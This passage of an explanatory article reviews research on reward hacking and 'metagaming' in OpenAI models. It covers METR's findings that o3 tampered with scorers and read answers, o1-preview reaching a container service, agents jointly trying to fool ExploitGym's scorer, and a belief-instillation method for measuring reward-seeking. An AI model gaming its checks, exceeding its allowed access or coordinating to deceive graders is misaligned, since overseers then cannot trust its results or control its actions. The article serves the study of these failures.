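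OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a later example. An agent tasked with recreating a software package found an unknown vulnerability in its testing interface, used it to reach the original package, copied the code into its submission and received a high reward. The grader evidently accepted a working copy without checking where it came from. The decompiled reference solutions had exposed the same gap by early 2025. Together, the cases suggest that this kind of gap is hard to close, though they involve different models and tasks and so don't show that OpenAI left one particular fault unfixed.

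### Exploits in tests of o1 and o3

A much-discussed case comes from OpenAI's safety tests of o1-preview. According to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), the model was attempting a cybersecurity challenge that required breaking into a system to retrieve a secret text called a flag. The challenge was supposed to run in a container, an isolated software environment, but the container failed to start. The model scanned the network, found the service that managed the containers, connected to it and started the challenge.

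*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* calls this a clear instance of reward hacking and concludes that retrieving the flag was all that mattered to the model's "fitness function". That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because retrieving the flag was the goal of the test, and the account doesn't show that o1-preview was ever rewarded for retrieving flags in training. A model that had learned to complete many kinds of tasks might have done the same. It is also debatable whether restarting a broken challenge counts as cheating.

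The evidence about o3 is more extensive. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems complete long tasks on their own, tested the model before its release. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 often tried to raise its score by changing the scoring code or finding the answers used to check its work. METR's task sets include HCAST, which mainly covers software work, and RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering.

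| Tasks | Runs with reward hacking | Total runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of HCAST | 8 | 1,087 | 0.7% |
| All of RE-Bench, except one ambiguous task | 39 | 128 | 30% |
| RE-Bench: make a kernel faster | 6 | 24 | 25% |
| RE-Bench: build a system that solves contest problems in Rust | 12 | 28 | 43% |
| RE-Bench: speed up a model-training script | 21 | 21 | 100% |

A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip. In one version of the kernel task, METR's scorer computed the correct answer, then timed o3's kernel and compared its output with that answer. o3 wrote code that searched the running scorer for the answer and returned it. The code also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish. The kernel therefore appeared correct and almost infinitely fast.

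This exploit shows that METR's scorer checked the output and the elapsed time, but not whether the kernel had done the calculation. It doesn't show what OpenAI's graders checked. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests. It treats the behaviour as evidence that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and then did the same on these presumably similar tasks.

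Some of METR's results support this explanation over a simple misunderstanding. After o3 proposed the kernel exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. When asked to speed up a training script, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 attempts. The rate was 70% when METR told it not to reward hack, and 95% when METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. With 20 attempts per prompt, a difference of 10 percentage points is only two attempts, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating.

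In the Rust task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to the contest problems, although METR had not supplied any. METR counted this as reward hacking because o3 could have learned it in training. OpenAI's training environments sometimes contained solutions by mistake, and a model that had earned reward by finding them might well look for them elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has traced o3's behavior to those environments.

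The cheating may have other explanations. METR suggests that o3 may have treated some tasks as games in which unconventional solutions were part of the challenge. In RE-Bench, o3 could also read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have drawn the model's attention to it. o3 cheated more than 40 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST. Because the rate depends so heavily on the test, these figures cannot be used to estimate how often o3 cheated in training. They could also be too low, because each of METR's two detection methods missed some cheats that the other caught.

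METR took its figures from an earlier version of o3 and saw similar behaviour in the released model, so whatever OpenAI did between the two versions to discourage it did not eliminate it.

### What o3 wrote about its graders

OpenAI also looked for the origin of o3's focus on graders by studying checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. These checkpoints came from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety or alignment training. OpenAI published the results in March 2026 as *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya.

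The researchers ran Apollo Research's tests for deceptive behaviour on the checkpoints. This stretch of training raised the share of responses that mentioned a possible alignment test from 2% to 20.6%, as noted earlier. OpenAI was not training the model on such tests, and the share stayed at zero in tests of engineering ability.

*Metagaming* is the study's term for a model's broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. For example, a model playing a mining company's assistant is metagaming if it considers what a grader would want the assistant to do. Metagaming rose in both the alignment tests and the engineering tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, since metagaming also increased on a test where reasoning length stayed about the same. The model also began searching its environment for a grader more often.

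Later safety training reduced metagaming much more on one test than on another. On an impossible coding task, the rate fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the last checkpoint and the released o3. On a test that pressures the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight in that test or had only stopped writing about it.

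The rise in metagaming suggests that thinking about the grader helped the model earn reward, since a model that correctly guesses what a grader will check is more likely to pass. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that metagaming is useful in many environments, but they didn't test this by changing the rewards.

#### Why the guesses are not evidence of real graders

Some of the chains of thought contain specific ideas about grading. On the impossible coding task, the reasoning mentions that hidden tests might run after the model submits its answer. In the falsified-records test, it mentions that another model might rate how believable the response is, or that the score might depend on the "presence of certain keywords".

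Such passages are poor evidence of how OpenAI's graders work. The model was responding to Apollo's scenarios, which were not part of its training, and it listed several incompatible possibilities. Programmers often write about hidden tests and keyword matching online, so the model could have learned of both in pre-training. Mistaken reasoning also counts as metagaming under the study's definition. For example, a model can recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience to dangerous instructions.

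The July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, included a serious mistake of this sort. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which they had to retrieve flags. METR (2026) reports that the agents organised several group efforts to fool or tamper with the test's automated scorer.

Some of the agents had read ExploitGym's paper and published code, and concluded that the scorer would check both the flag and whether they had obtained it through the intended vulnerability. Most had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they thought the flag was not enough. OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame" because its internal version of the scorer never checked which vulnerability the agents had used, so the extra work could not have raised their scores.

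These agents had read real grading code but were still wrong about the grader they faced. The o3 checkpoints had no such code when they speculated about keywords. A model's guess about a grader can explain its behavior, but OpenAI would have to confirm that the grader existed.

### Measuring how much a model follows its grader

A chain of thought may not show whether a model's belief about the grader changed what it did. In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research addressed this by changing the model's belief and observing how it then behaved. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

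The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, training manuals and meeting transcripts, that presented a grader's preferences as fact. The documents described what the grader and other parties wanted, but never showed a model acting on that information. The researchers did not rely on stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

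A single belief would be hard to interpret. Suppose the documents state that graders reward single quotation marks in code, and the model starts using them. It may want to please the grader, or it may have assumed that users like single quotation marks too. The researchers therefore set the grader against another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, and trained two copies of the same checkpoint:

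- The first copy learned that the grader wants a certain behaviour, f, and that the other party wants the opposite.
- The second copy learned the reverse.

The *grader gap* is the rate of f in the first copy minus the rate of f in the second. It is positive if the model tends to side with the grader, negative if it tends to side with the other party, and zero if the beliefs make no difference.

One test looked at whether two copies of the model would break a promise. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needed that tool to finish a coding task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

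| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than the earlier checkpoint's on what it believed the grader wanted. The difference was similar in a second test, about falsifying records.

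For most comparisons, the researchers expressed the gap in log-odds, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. The log-odds of a rate p are log(p / (1 − p)). For the late checkpoint, the log-odds are 1.9 at a rate of 87% and −2.3 at 9%, so the gap is 4.2. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for the early checkpoint.

#### The trend during o3's training

Breaking a promise is a loaded choice, so the researchers also used three coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They used 14 coding evaluations to test four checkpoints from o3's capability training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European Union law. The researchers trained a separate copy of each checkpoint for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions, which made 36 copies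 per checkpoint.

On average, the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints whenever the grader was one of the two parties. When the grader was not one of them, for example when users disagreed with OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on the promise-keeping task. It was smaller on two other evaluations, where some pairings showed no clear increase.

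One alternative explanation is that later checkpoints absorbed the documents better. The comparison with other parties doesn't fully exclude this. If the model was nearly indifferent between users and leadership, absorbing the documents better would leave that gap near zero but make a slight early preference for the grader look larger. The researchers examined this explanation and others, such as longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately explained the trend.

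#### Checks on the method

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On the short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which moved the model towards users but did not overcome its original lean towards the grader. Their explanation is reasonable, and it means the method can point to the wrong party when a preference is weak.

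A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one of the style choices on the short Python tasks, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had already observed that gpt-oss-120b adopted cheating more strongly than Kimi did, which is consistent with the larger increase in gpt-oss-120b's gap.

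The method has other limits. The researchers had to revise their documents and training procedure many times to get reliable results, so a gap of zero in another model might only mean that the procedure had failed. The documents could also have had effects besides instilling the intended belief. In the promise-keeping test, both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promises much less often than that checkpoint did before reading any documents, perhaps because all the documents dealt with honesty. The evidence of a trend comes from one training run, and the checkpoints had not yet had the safety training that the released o3 received.

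The grader gap's main limitation for studying reward design is that it measures how closely a model follows its grader, not what the grader rewards. The researchers made up the preferences for quotation marks and the other styles, but one late checkpoint wrote "I know from training details" that OpenAI's code graders look for single quotation marks. It had learned this from the invented documents. An outsider who saw only that chain of thought could easily have mistaken it for inside information.

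### Frequent exploits and a low hacking rate

In the metagaming study, OpenAI wrote that the observed rate of successful reward hacking across all training environments "remained very low" during the part of o3's training it examined. A year earlier, OpenAI had reported exploits that affected nearly every training environment. The statements seem to conflict, but there are several ways both could be true.

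The two findings may come from different training. OpenAI hasn't said that the unnamed 2025 model was o3. Even if it was, the metagaming study covers only part of o3's capability training, and the two large exploits might have appeared outside that part. OpenAI also patched each exploit after finding it, so if the study covers a later part of the training, that part would contain few instances of them.

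The statements also measure different things. The 2025 paper describes how many environments the exploits affected, while the 2026 study describes how often hacking succeeded. In an invented example, coding makes up a fifth of all attempts, and an exploit appears in 30% of the coding attempts for 2% of the run before OpenAI fixes it. The exploit would be a serious problem during that period, but over the whole run it would account for about 0.1% of attempts (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.02), which someone could fairly call very low.

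OpenAI may have missed some of the hacking. The 2026 study counts only hacking that OpenAI observed, and it doesn't give a number. The 95% detection rate from 2025 applies to two exploits that were easy to recognise afterwards, and the rate for unknown exploits could be much lower. The study also counts only successful hacking, so a model could often search for a grader and find nothing without being counted.

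Patching and averaging can reconcile the two statements without assuming that OpenAI missed much, but OpenAI has not published the figures that would show which explanation is right.

If the rate really was low, something other than successful cheating may have made o3 focus more on its graders. A programmer who expects hidden tests to include an empty list will make sure the program can handle one. That guess about the grader leads to better code and an honest pass. Training could reinforce such guesses thousands of times without a single exploit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their work, that neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. A model can learn one narrow trick without reasoning about graders, and a reward-seeking model can behave well. The growing grader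 gap is therefore not evidence that o3's graders were easy to fool.

The low rate does not apply to OpenAI's later models either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls reward hacking "a common problem in training and evaluations". OpenAI re-examined a training run that had contributed to the main model in that incident. It found that attempts to search for hidden files or evaluation code, inspect system settings and probe the limits of tools had increased during the run, and that training then reinforced them.
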